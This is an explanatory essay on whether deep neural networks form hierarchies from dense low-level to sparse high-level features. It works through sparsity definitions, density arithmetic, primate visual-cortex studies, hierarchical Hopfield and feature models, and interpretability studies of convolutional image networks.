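# Hierarchies of features in deep networks, from dense low-level patterns to sparse high-level ones

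## What do hierarchy, dense and sparse mean in a neural network?

A deep neural network uses a series of steps called layers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. Researchers commonly describe the layers of a trained network as a hierarchy in which early layers detect simple patterns that appear almost everywhere, such as edges in an image, and later layers combine these into complicated patterns that appear rarely, such as a particular breed of dog. They call the common patterns "dense" and the rare ones "sparse". This description is hard to test because "sparse" has at least four meanings in this literature and "hierarchy" has two.

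### Layers, activations and receptive fields

A layer consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that arrive from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum. In the notation of Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, slightly simplified, neuron i outputs

xᵢ = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ )

where the yⱼ are the outputs of the previous layer and the wᵢⱼ are the weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on some examples. The outputs are called activations, and the list of a layer's activations for one input is its representation of that input.

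The usual choice for f, at least in image networks, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights +1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels outputs 0.7 if their brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.2. If the brightnesses are swapped, the sum is −0.7 and the output is 0. The neuron detects one sort of edge, bright on the left and dark on the right. Because the ReLU gives exact zeros, "active" can mean "above zero". The older logistic function never quite reaches zero, so counting active neurons requires a cut-off, and the count depends on which cut-off is chosen.

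Image networks have traditionally relied on convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give two reasons for this design: nearby pixels tend to form local motifs, and a motif that can appear in one place can appear anywhere. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so their output changes little when a motif shifts slightly.

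The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can influence it, and in a convolutional network it grows with depth. With filters three pixels wide, a first-layer unit depends on a patch 3 pixels across, a second-layer unit on 5 and a third-layer unit on 7. A pooling step that halves the resolution after the first layer widens the second layer's patch to 8. The architecture therefore determines part of the hierarchy before any training. For example, no amount of training would let an early unit respond to the whole of a dog that fills the picture.

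Most language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. An operation called attention brings in information from other tokens, including distant ones, so there is no slowly widening patch. Even the first layer can combine words that are a page apart. Each update stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The entries of the stream can be positive or negative and are hardly ever exactly zero, so counting zeros there is pointless.

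### Features as neurons and as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, one neuron represents the feature by being active when the property is present. A direction can also represent a feature. A direction is a fixed pattern of activations across many neurons, which the network adds to the representation more or less strongly.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate this with a vision transformer. They added its representation of a picture of an elephant to its representation of a picture of a pink ball, and got roughly its representation of a picture that contains both. Subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" leaves about the same pattern as subtracting "elephant" from "pink elephant", and that pattern is the direction for "pink". In ten further examples, the sums matched the combined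 pictures better than a baseline did (p < 10⁻⁵), while the same test on raw pixels showed no significant effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples show that features can add up in this way, but they are weak evidence that all features in all layers do.

If features are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition, and looking at neurons one by one will then not reveal them. The usual tool for the job is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small extra network that a researcher trains on the recorded activations of one layer. It contains a dictionary of directions dₖ, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For a representation y, it computes a strength zₖ ≥ 0 for every dictionary item and rebuilds the representation as

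ŷ = b + Σₖ zₖ dₖ

where b is a constant offset. In the basic version, training lowers ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, so most strengths end up at zero. The dictionary items are called latents. A latent that is active on pictures of dogs and on little else is a candidate for a "dog" feature.

There is some evidence that this general kind of rewriting makes representations easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues cite an older experiment on word vectors, in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They got 57% right when the groups came from the raw vectors and 71% when they came from a sparse version. But the researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ makes latents rarer without changing the network under study. This matters when comparing one layer's latents with another's.

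### Four meanings of "sparse"

Suppose that an imaginary layer has six units, and that ten photographs pass through it. A 1 marks an active unit.

| Photograph | edge | eye | wheel | animal | dog | car | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Dog beside a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
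| Doll | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Brick wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Clear sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| **Density** | 90% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 20% | |

*Feature density* is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active. You can calculate it by counting the active entries in a unit's column. The edge unit is dense because it is active on 90% of inputs, while the dog unit is sparse because it is active on only 20%. *Activation sparsity* is the fraction of units that are zero for one input, which you can calculate by counting the zeros in that input's row. The psychologist Daniel Graham makes the same distinction in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, using neuroscientists' terms. A layer has lifetime sparseness if each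 unit is rarely active, and population sparseness if few units are active at once.

Averaged over the whole table, the two measures must agree, because mean density and mean activation sparsity add up to 100% for any table of this sort. Here 25 of the 60 cells are active, so the mean density is 42% and the mean activation sparsity is 58%. This is perhaps one reason why, as Graham notes, systems that people call sparse usually score high on both. The measures need not agree for a single row or column. For the brick wall, 83% of the units are at zero, but the one active unit is the densest in the layer. For the dog beside a car, no unit is at zero, although "dog" and "car" are both rare.

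The averages no longer agree once features are directions. If each of the ten photographs has its own feature, stored as a distinct pattern of six positive activations, every feature has a density of 10%, which is very sparse. But activation sparsity is 0%, because no neuron falls to zero. We therefore cannot tell how rare a layer's features are by counting inactive neurons.

Both measures also depend on the inputs. Graham stresses that a code is sparse only for some set of inputs, and the dog unit in the table would have a density of 100% on an album of dog photographs. The measures also depend on what is counted. Nearly every photograph contains an edge somewhere, but an edge of one particular orientation at one particular spot is uncommon. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reproduce patches of natural images with as few active elements as possible, and the elements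 it learned resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex. Edges are therefore a standard example of both dense features and sparse codes, depending on whether one counts pictures or positions.

*Spatial sparsity* means that the informative parts of the input, not the network, fill few positions, with uninformative ones between them. If you cut the dog photograph into a hundred squares, the eyes might take up two. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) defines this precisely in an artificial task, where each patch has s(s₀ + 1) positions and only s of them, anywhere in the patch, carry information. With s = 2 and s₀ = 4, two of the ten positions carry information.

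*Compositional sparsity* means that the function a network has to compute can be built from steps that each depend on only a few variables. For example, an arbitrary yes-or-no function of eight yes-or-no inputs needs a table of 2⁸ = 256 entries. If the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only seven tables of four entries each, or 28 entries in total. Such savings allow deep networks to represent these functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones.

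None of this limits how often the intermediate results are active. For example, if each step computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is on, and each of the eight original inputs is set by a coin flip, then the intermediate results at every level are active half the time.

### Parts and kinds

In a part-whole hierarchy, higher features combine lower ones. Mézard describes a photograph of a lecture hall that contains students. Each student has a head, and each head has eyes, a nose and a mouth. In a taxonomic hierarchy, higher features are more general. For example, "animal" is above "dog" and "cat".

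Features tend to become sparser from parts to wholes, and denser from specific categories to general ones. In the table, "eye" is active on 50% of the photographs, while "dog", a whole that includes eyes, is active on 20%. "Animal", the more general category, is active on 40%. If the detectors are accurate, "animal" must be active at least as often as "dog", because every dog is an animal. A whole isn't always rarer than its parts, since a dog seen from behind shows no eyes. How much rarer it is depends on how the network combines the parts.

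"Dog" and "animal" are both high-level features in the usual sense, since a network computes each of them from many parts of the image through several steps. A late layer could therefore contain common features and still be at the top of a hierarchy. The training task also affects density. A network that sorts images into 1,000 equally frequent classes, with one output unit active per image, has output features with a density of 0.1%. If the same network were trained to tell animals from vehicles, the density would be 50%.

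### Where the picture came from

The idea of a feature hierarchy is older than deep learning. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 cells as simple. A simple cell has distinct regions where light raises or lowers its firing, and it responds best to a slit or an edge at one orientation in one place. Turning the slit or edge by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70 were complex cells, whose responses depended on orientation but not on exact position. One of them responded to a horizontal slit anywhere within a field three degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells receive input from simple ones, but they inferred this from the responses and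 did not trace the connections.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) built this scheme into a simulated network in which layers that detect patterns alternate with layers that tolerate shifts in position. After training without labels, each position-tolerant cell in the last layer responded to only one stimulus pattern, wherever it appeared, and each pattern activated only one such cell. This is about as sparse as a layer can get by either of the first two measures, but the result is for patterns that had been shown to the network many times.

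The version that most people now repeat comes from the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues. In it, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects motifs made of edges, the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects. This sequence orders features by content, not by how often they are active. The review also does not treat high-level features as symbols. It defines a symbol as something whose only property is that it is identical or non-identical to other symbols, and contrasts this with the large activity vectors of neural networks. The idea that features go from dense and sensory to sparse and symbol-like with depth therefore adds two claims to the review's account: that deeper features are active less often, and that they are more like symbols.

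For measurements to be able to contradict the full claim, it has to say something like this about a trained network:

- The region of the input that actually affects a feature grows with depth, and not merely the region that the wiring would allow.
- The median density of features falls from early to late layers, on the same inputs, with the same rule for "active" and the same unit of counting, and it falls by more than in an untrained network of the same shape.
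- Activation sparsity rises with depth on the same terms.
- Late features are close to all-or-nothing, and they hold steady when position, lighting or wording changes and the content does not.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A late layer full of features for broad categories like "animal" would count against the claim that density falls with depth, but not against the claim that receptive fields grow. If each first-layer filter were active at only one position in a hundred, density would already be so low that it could fall little in later layers.

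## Should features built from other features be active more rarely?

The usual reason to expect density to fall with depth is that a combination of parts occurs less often than each part alone. If a unit is active only when k parts are all present, and each part is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others, then the unit's density is pᵏ. Three parts that each appear on 20% of inputs appear together on only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them. A unit one layer higher that needs three such combinations would be active on about one input in two million.

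*Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response Properties Along the Visual Cortical Hierarchy* describes a simulated visual cortex that behaves roughly this way. Neurons at its lowest level respond to single edges, neurons one level up respond only to a particular configuration of edges in a particular place, and average selectivity rises from level to level.

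Most useful features, though, respond to any of several combinations. A dog detector has to respond to a dog on the left or on the right, sitting or running. Suppose each combination requires k independent parts, each present with probability p. If a unit is active whenever at least one of m independent combinations is present, its density is 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ. With p = 0.2, k = 3 and m = 25, the density is 1 − 0.992²⁵ ≈ 0.18, so allowing 25 alternatives almost cancels the reduction from requiring three parts together.

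Convolutional networks can do both. A filter with a high threshold works roughly as an AND, and pooling works as an OR over nearby positions. The Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial learning task, includes such alternatives, which are called synonyms. But the effects of AND and OR on density cancel only if m is in a narrow range. The table shows the calculation repeated over four layers, with each layer's density used as the next layer's p and all units still treated as independent.

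| Combinations per unit (m) | Parts | 1 layer up | 2 layers up | 3 layers up | 4 layers up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00005% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 25 | 20% | 18% | 14% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 28 | 20% | 20% | 21% | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 20% | 21% | 26% | 40% | 86% |

Near the balance point, each layer multiplies a small deviation in density by about 2.7. Density is therefore unlikely to stay constant through many layers unless something corrects the deviations.

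The neuron's bias, a constant added to the weighted sum before the ReLU, could do this. For example, a neuron might give a weight of 1 to each of three parts, again with p = 0.2. With a bias of −2, it is active only when all three parts are present, which happens on 0.8% of inputs. With a bias of −1, any two parts are enough (10.4%), and with a bias of 0, any one part is enough (48.8%). So the same weights can give a rare feature or a common one, depending on the bias, which training adjusts.

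Parts in real data are correlated. For example, eyes, noses and mouths mostly occur together because faces have all three. Suppose each appears in 20% of pictures, 90% of the pictures with an eye also have a nose, and 90% of the pictures with both also have a mouth. All three then appear in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 16% of pictures, about twenty times the 0.8% expected if the parts were independent. Training probably favours such combinations, since a detector for parts that almost never occur together does little to reduce the error.

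Positive correlation between the alternatives, by contrast, lowers the unit's density. If the unit responds to any of 25 combinations, each with a density of 0.8%, its own density ranges from 20% when they never occur together to 0.8% when they always do. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't by itself determine whether density falls.

### Constant sparseness in the monkey visual system

Neuroscientists have looked for this balance in the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream*, compared V4 and IT neurons in rhesus macaques. The IT neurons were more selective for conjunctions of visual features, which corresponds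 to the AND, and more tolerant of changes in position and size, which corresponds to the OR. Yet the two areas had closely matched densities. In both, the average neuron fired at more than half of its highest observed rate for about 10% of natural images.

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, found that visual areas V4 and IT encode natural images about equally well, but that IT is more sensitive to scrambling, which is evidence that it is more selective.

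The 2012 study also found that, within each area, sparser neurons were more selective for conjunctions and less tolerant. This is expected if selectivity lowers density and tolerance raises it. However, the finding is a correlation across neurons, and it comes from two neighbouring stages of a longer chain.

Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues examined a trade-off between object selectivity and tolerance in IT in 2007. I see no real conflict between their result and *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, although the latter found that sparser IT neurons were more tolerant (r = 0.55 for changes of size, 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation). It measured tolerance by whether a neuron kept the same preferences among eight shapes when their size changed, even if it fired much less overall. A neuron can therefore prefer the same shape at every size but fire strongly at only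 one. Only the tolerance that keeps a neuron firing raises its density.

A newer study, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), extends the comparison down to V1. The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, with two monkeys for each area. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to estimate the responses to 1.2 million images. They measured sparseness by skewness, which is high when a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest. The distributions were similar in V1 and V4, and both areas had many neurons that were not sparse at all. Predicted and recorded skewness agreed only moderately (r = 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4). The predictions were good enough to use for 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons, though prediction accuracy depended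 only weakly on how sparse the neuron was.

The recording method can affect measured sparsity more than the choice of brain area does, so comparisons between areas measured in different ways are unreliable. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer of awake monkeys* reports that only about 0.5% of neurons in the upper part of V1 reached half of their maximum response to a given image. That is much sparser than earlier electrode estimates for V1. Electrodes tend to pick out neurons that fire often, while the imaging study recorded a large, dense population at once. Comparing its figure with the 10% for V4 and IT would suggest that density rises twentyfold along the stream, but this could partly reflect the difference in methods.

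Measured density also depends on the formula. Rolls and Tovee (1995) divided the square of a neuron's mean firing rate by the mean of its squared rates. For a neuron that is either silent or firing at one fixed rate, the result equals its density. Neurons in the monkey temporal cortex averaged 0.65 over 68 stimuli, which is very dense. After spontaneous firing was subtracted, the average was 0.33 for all the stimuli and 0.60 for the faces alone.

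### Why a network might keep its activity sparse

If AND and OR can produce almost any density, a low density may have some other explanation. Horace Barlow argued in 1972 that higher sensory centres represent the input as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. He expected fewer neurons to be active at higher levels.

Olshausen and Field's 1996 model turned the general idea into a quantity to minimise, the error in the reconstructed image patch plus a penalty on activity. Sparse autoencoders later adopted the same trade-off. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* gives two further reasons for sparseness. Later stages receive a simple code, and simple learning rules can in principle change a sparse code faster than one in which many units are active at once.

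However, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes for Natural Images* found that a sparse coding model's measured sparseness can fall during training.

Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky studied a related arrangement in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (2014), in which a small input layer feeds a larger and sparser one. Each stimulus produced a cluster of noisy inputs. When the connections were random, the larger layer amplified the noise, and sparser layers amplified it more. Sparseness helped only when the connections reflected the clusters. A very sparse layer then reduced both the noise and the overlap between stimuli, which made classification easier.

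Of these arguments, only Barlow's gives a reason to expect late layers to be sparser than early ones. An equal penalty on activity in every layer would tend to make all the layers sparse, without making each layer sparser than the one before it.

### Strokes and concepts in a hierarchical Hopfield model

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores patterns so that it can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. *A Mathematical Analysis of Hierarchical Hopfield Models* (Heydenreich, Hirsch and Löwe, 2026) studies a version that uses sparse combinations by design. It has N input units, a layer of M "strokes" and a layer of P "concepts". Each stroke is a random set of input units that includes each unit with probability log N / N, so a typical stroke has about log N units, or about nine when N = 10,000.

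A concept is a set of L strokes, and its picture on the input units is all of their units switched on together. For example, the letter F consists of a vertical stroke and two horizontal ones. To recognise a concept, the network does the following:

1. It activates a stroke if at least κ log N of the stroke's units are on, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
2. It counts how many active strokes each concept contains, and picks the concept with the highest count.

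The first step makes mistakes. It misses strokes that happen to be too small to reach the threshold, and it may activate some that do not belong to the concept. The main theorem gives conditions under which the second step still picks the right concept. Suppose that the network misses at most a fraction δ of the true strokes, that it wrongly activates at most ρ others, and that no rival concept shares more than t strokes with the right one. Retrieval then succeeds if

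t + ρ < (1 − δ)L.

This is because the right concept keeps at least (1 − δ)L strokes, while any other concept has at most the t shared strokes plus the ρ wrong ones. If L = 10, δ = 0.2, ρ = 2 and t = 5, the right concept has at least 8 strokes and any other has at most 7.

The rest of the theorem bounds how often these conditions fail. If the concepts are random sets of strokes, the probability that some rival shares more than t strokes with the right concept is at most

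P · C(L, t+1) · (L/M)^(t+1)

where C(L, t+1) is the number of ways to choose t + 1 strokes from L. With M = 10,000 strokes, a million concepts and the numbers above, this is about 2 in 10 billion. Missed strokes are the bigger problem. With κ = 0.5, about 5% of strokes are too small to reach the threshold. The network would therefore find all ten strokes of a concept only about 61% of the time, but at least eight of them about 99% of the time. This is why it helps that Heydenreich and colleagues do not require perfect strokes.

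The count needs a correction when concepts have different numbers of strokes. An E contains all three strokes of an F, so both letters get a count of three on a picture of an F. Subtracting a small penalty for each stroke in a letter gives F the higher score on that picture, and E still scores higher on a picture of an E.

If every concept in this model appears equally often, each input unit is on for about 0.9% of pictures, a stroke is active for L/M = 0.1% of them, and a concept for one in a million. With 100 concepts, however, a concept would be active for 1% of pictures, ten times as often as a stroke. Concepts are active more rarely than strokes only when there are more than M/L concepts, here 1,000. Heydenreich and colleagues also argue that depth alone does not change how storage capacity grows with N, and that exceeding the classical limit requires a suitable nonlinearity.

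### The Hierarchical Feature Model

Strokes and concepts form a part-whole hierarchy. The Hierarchical Feature Model (HFM) orders features from broad to detailed instead, which is closer to a taxonomy. It is a probability distribution over strings of n binary features, s₁ to sₙ, where s₁ is the broadest and sₙ the most detailed. Let m be the position of the most detailed feature that is on, with m = 0 if all are off. The probability of the string s is

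h(s) = e^(−gm) / Z

where g ≥ 0 controls how quickly detail becomes improbable, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The strings 001, 011, 101 and 111 all have m = 3, so they are equally likely. This has an odd consequence for a taxonomy. Every dog is an animal, but in the HFM a detailed feature that is on leaves each broader feature on or off with equal probability.

In *Absolute abstraction*, Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) propose that deep layers approach the HFM distribution as they learn from increasingly varied data. They give the example of extending a representation of Earth's animals to include animals from many other planets. The representation needs new broad features to describe the larger collection, and if space is limited, it may stop distinguishing whales from dolphins.

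They formalise this with renormalisation, a method from physics. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe a renormalisation step as coarse-graining, which removes fine detail, followed by rescaling, which re-expresses what remains so that it still gives the right large-scale behaviour. For Caputo and colleagues, broader data take the place of rescaling. Each of their steps does this:

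1. Add a new broad feature, on with probability ½ regardless of the others, and move every old feature down one place.
2. With probability α, switch all the features off. The value of α keeps the entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a string, the same as before.
3. Remove the most detailed feature.

With α fixed, n steps push out every original feature, so the starting distribution no longer matters. The resulting distribution is a fixed point, so a further step leaves it unchanged. Caputo and colleagues show that this fixed point is the distribution of the n broadest features in an HFM with infinitely many features, where α = 1 − 2e^(−g).

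How often each feature is active follows from the same steps. The feature at level k entered as a coin flip and has since been through k rounds in which it could be switched off. Its density is therefore

(1 − α)ᵏ / 2.

With α = 0.2, the broadest feature has a density of 40%, the fifth 16% and the tenth about 5%. The counting argument's pᵏ also shrinks by a constant factor with each added condition, so both accounts make specific features rare. But in the counting argument specific features appear last, because deeper layers add conditions, whereas in the renormalisation argument deeper layers remove the specific features and keep the broad ones.

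Caputo and colleagues tested the HFM on two kinds of small network. One was a deep belief network, a stack of layers of binary units trained one layer at a time to model the data. It had ten layers, from 500 units down to 5. They trained it on collections that grew from digits to letters, clothing and finally small photographs, and measured how far the distribution of states in layers 5 to 9 was from the best-fitting HFM. The distance generally shrank with depth. As the data became broader, it first shrank and then grew. In one series, adding the photographs made the representation collapse, which they attribute to the network's limited capacity.

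The second kind was an autoencoder, which squeezes an image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it. Caputo and colleagues used a narrow layer of 12 units and turned their values into zeros and ones. The distribution of these binary states moved closer to the fixed point both as they added layers and as they broadened the data from the digit 2 to all digits, letters and clothing. The ten most common states of a six-layer autoencoder trained on the broadest data were also the ten most probable at the fixed point.

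These tests give limited evidence about density, because Caputo and colleagues first swapped the zeros and ones of individual units so that the most common state became all zeros. A unit treated as off 90% of the time in the comparison with the HFM could therefore be on 90% of the time in the network. They then searched for the order of units that fitted the HFM best. This makes a close match easier to get, so the trends are more informative than how closely any one network matched.

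### What the accounts predict about density and depth

If units only combine parts, density should fall by orders of magnitude within a few layers. If the balance that Rust and DiCarlo found also holds in artificial networks, density should stay level while selectivity and tolerance both rise. An equal penalty on activity in every layer could also keep density level, without any rise in selectivity.

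In the Hopfield model, the answer depends on the number of categories. A late layer with a few broad categories should be denser than the layer of parts below it, while one with very many narrow categories should be sparser. In the HFM tests, the g fitted to the autoencoders moved towards log 2 with greater depth and broader training data. At g = log 2, α is zero and every feature has a density of 50%, so deeper layers trained on broader data should become denser, at least after swapping zeros and ones.

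A flat density profile would therefore be consistent with a network that builds a hierarchy or one that doesn't. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure selectivity and tolerance separately, for example by scrambling an image's parts in one test and moving the whole object in another.

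## What do successive layers of image networks respond to?

The usual evidence for a hierarchy in image networks comes from convolutional networks that researchers analyzed between 2013 and 2020. These networks are long out of date, but they are small enough to study one unit at a time.

### Tracing activations back to pixels

You can display a first-layer filter as a small picture, because its weights apply directly to pixels. Later filters apply to the outputs of other units, so their weights are much harder to read. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got round this by running a network backwards. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out what had caused one activation, they did the following:

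1. They set all the other activations in that layer to zero.
2. They undid each pooling step by putting the value back at the position it had come from, which they had recorded on the way up.
3. They applied the ReLU and then the layer's filters in reverse.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until they reached the pixels.

They did this for the nine strongest activations of randomly selected units. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Some fourth-layer units responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer units to whole keyboards or dogs in various poses. But one fifth-layer unit responded to the grass behind the objects.

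Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of an image with a grey square. A unit's activity fell sharply when the square hid the structure the tracing had picked out, which is good evidence that the tracing works. But in a picture of a car, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to text on the car, while the network's answer depended most on the wheel. So the strongest feature in a late layer doesn't always affect the output most.

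Deeper layers were also less sensitive to changes in the image. Small shifts changed the first layer's representation a lot and the seventh layer's much less. The network's output was stable when the image moved or changed size, but usually not when it rotated.

A unit's nine strongest activations reveal little about how often it is active, since a unit that responds most strongly to dog faces could also respond weakly to half of all images. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) raises the further problem that the people who interpret such pictures are usually the people who invented the method.

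### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used paid online workers to describe what the images that most activated each unit had in common. The workers labelled more units as simple elements and colours in early layers, and more as objects and scenes in late layers. In the network trained on ImageNet, units labelled as object parts were most common around the fourth convolutional layer.

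Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the matching. They assembled images in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials and textures, and added colour labels by computer. For each unit, they highlighted the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activation and compared this region with the region of every labelled concept. The score was

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

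and a unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 4%. In AlexNet, a network from 2012, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The labels were less reliable in early layers. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, partly because the collection had few words for low-level patterns.

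*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in the 11th convolutional layer matched 28 classes of object and 25 parts. Units in the 13th and last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object and 22 parts. The training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield", so the network had learned to detect objects because doing so helped it to tell scenes apart.

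The 4% threshold is lenient. If the highlighted region and the concept's region are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area to pass. But if a concept covers 1% of positions, the highlighted region would share only 1% of its area with it by chance. A better check is to test a unit on new images. One unit matched aeroplanes in the scene images with a score of 9%, and it distinguished ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

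Bau and colleagues also removed units by forcing their output to zero. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance. When only those 20 of the layer's 512 units were kept, accuracy was 77.7%. This is much stronger evidence for a part-whole hierarchy than the labels alone, because it shows that the network uses the objects in a scene to recognise it.

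However, neither study can show whether density falls with depth. Both define "active" as the top 0.5% or 1% of a unit's own activations, so every unit in every layer has the same density by definition.

The 2017 study also tested whether single units are the right thing to label. It replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which keep the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Features in that layer therefore line up with individual neurons far more often than chance would predict, though other features may still be spread over many neurons.

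### From curves to dog heads and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied how one layer's features produce the next layer's by examining the weights of InceptionV1, an image network that Google released in 2014. The paper calls a group of features and the weights between them a circuit.

Their clearest example is a family of units that each detect curves of one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. These units receive input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the earlier detector has the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. When it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

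In a simplified example with made-up weights, a unit detects arches using inputs from five positions along the arch. At each position, the weight is +1 for an early arch detector and −1 for an early detector of the upside-down shape. The unit's bias is −3.

- A complete arch gives 5 − 3 = 2, so the unit is active.
- An arch with one position hidden gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the unit is still active.
- An arch that matches at four positions, with an upside-down curve at the fifth, gives 4 − 1 − 3 = 0.
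- A fragment that matches at two positions gives a negative sum, which the ReLU turns into zero.

Olah and colleagues tested their understanding by writing a set of weights by hand. The resulting units behaved much like the originals, but the researchers could not explain the role of many small weights.

A second circuit, which spans four layers, recognises dog heads. One series of units responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. In each series, a unit for "head with neck" responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Later units respond to a head that faces either way. The head-with-neck units act as the AND in the counting argument, and the later units act as the OR. If left-facing and right-facing heads each appeared in 1% of images, and rarely together, the final unit would have a density of about 2%, twice that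 of the units for either direction, although it comes later and represents something more abstract.

Similarly, a car unit in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 responds to windows in the upper part of its input region and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This is an example of superposition. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Because such units respond to several features, a unit's density doesn't measure the density of any one feature.

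These circuits show that a trained network can build wholes from parts, as the standard picture describes. It is less certain how much of the network works this way, because Olah and colleagues chose examples they found illustrative. They also say their evidence that other networks contain the same features is anecdotal. Detectors for objects can also appear early. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, summarising a companion article, reports that InceptionV1's first five layers contain eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads.

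### When the classes separate

Another approach is to examine which images have similar representations, rather than what individual units respond to. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues did this in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), using ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, and 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. In each layer, they estimated how crowded the space of representations is around each image, then looked for peaks, which are crowded regions separated by emptier space. Finding the peaks requires no class labels.

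| Layer | Main peaks |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 148 | Several, including insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| 151 onwards | Individual classes |

The separation into classes was abrupt. At layer 142, 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, and by the end of the network 72% did. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which the first small crystals form in a cooling liquid.

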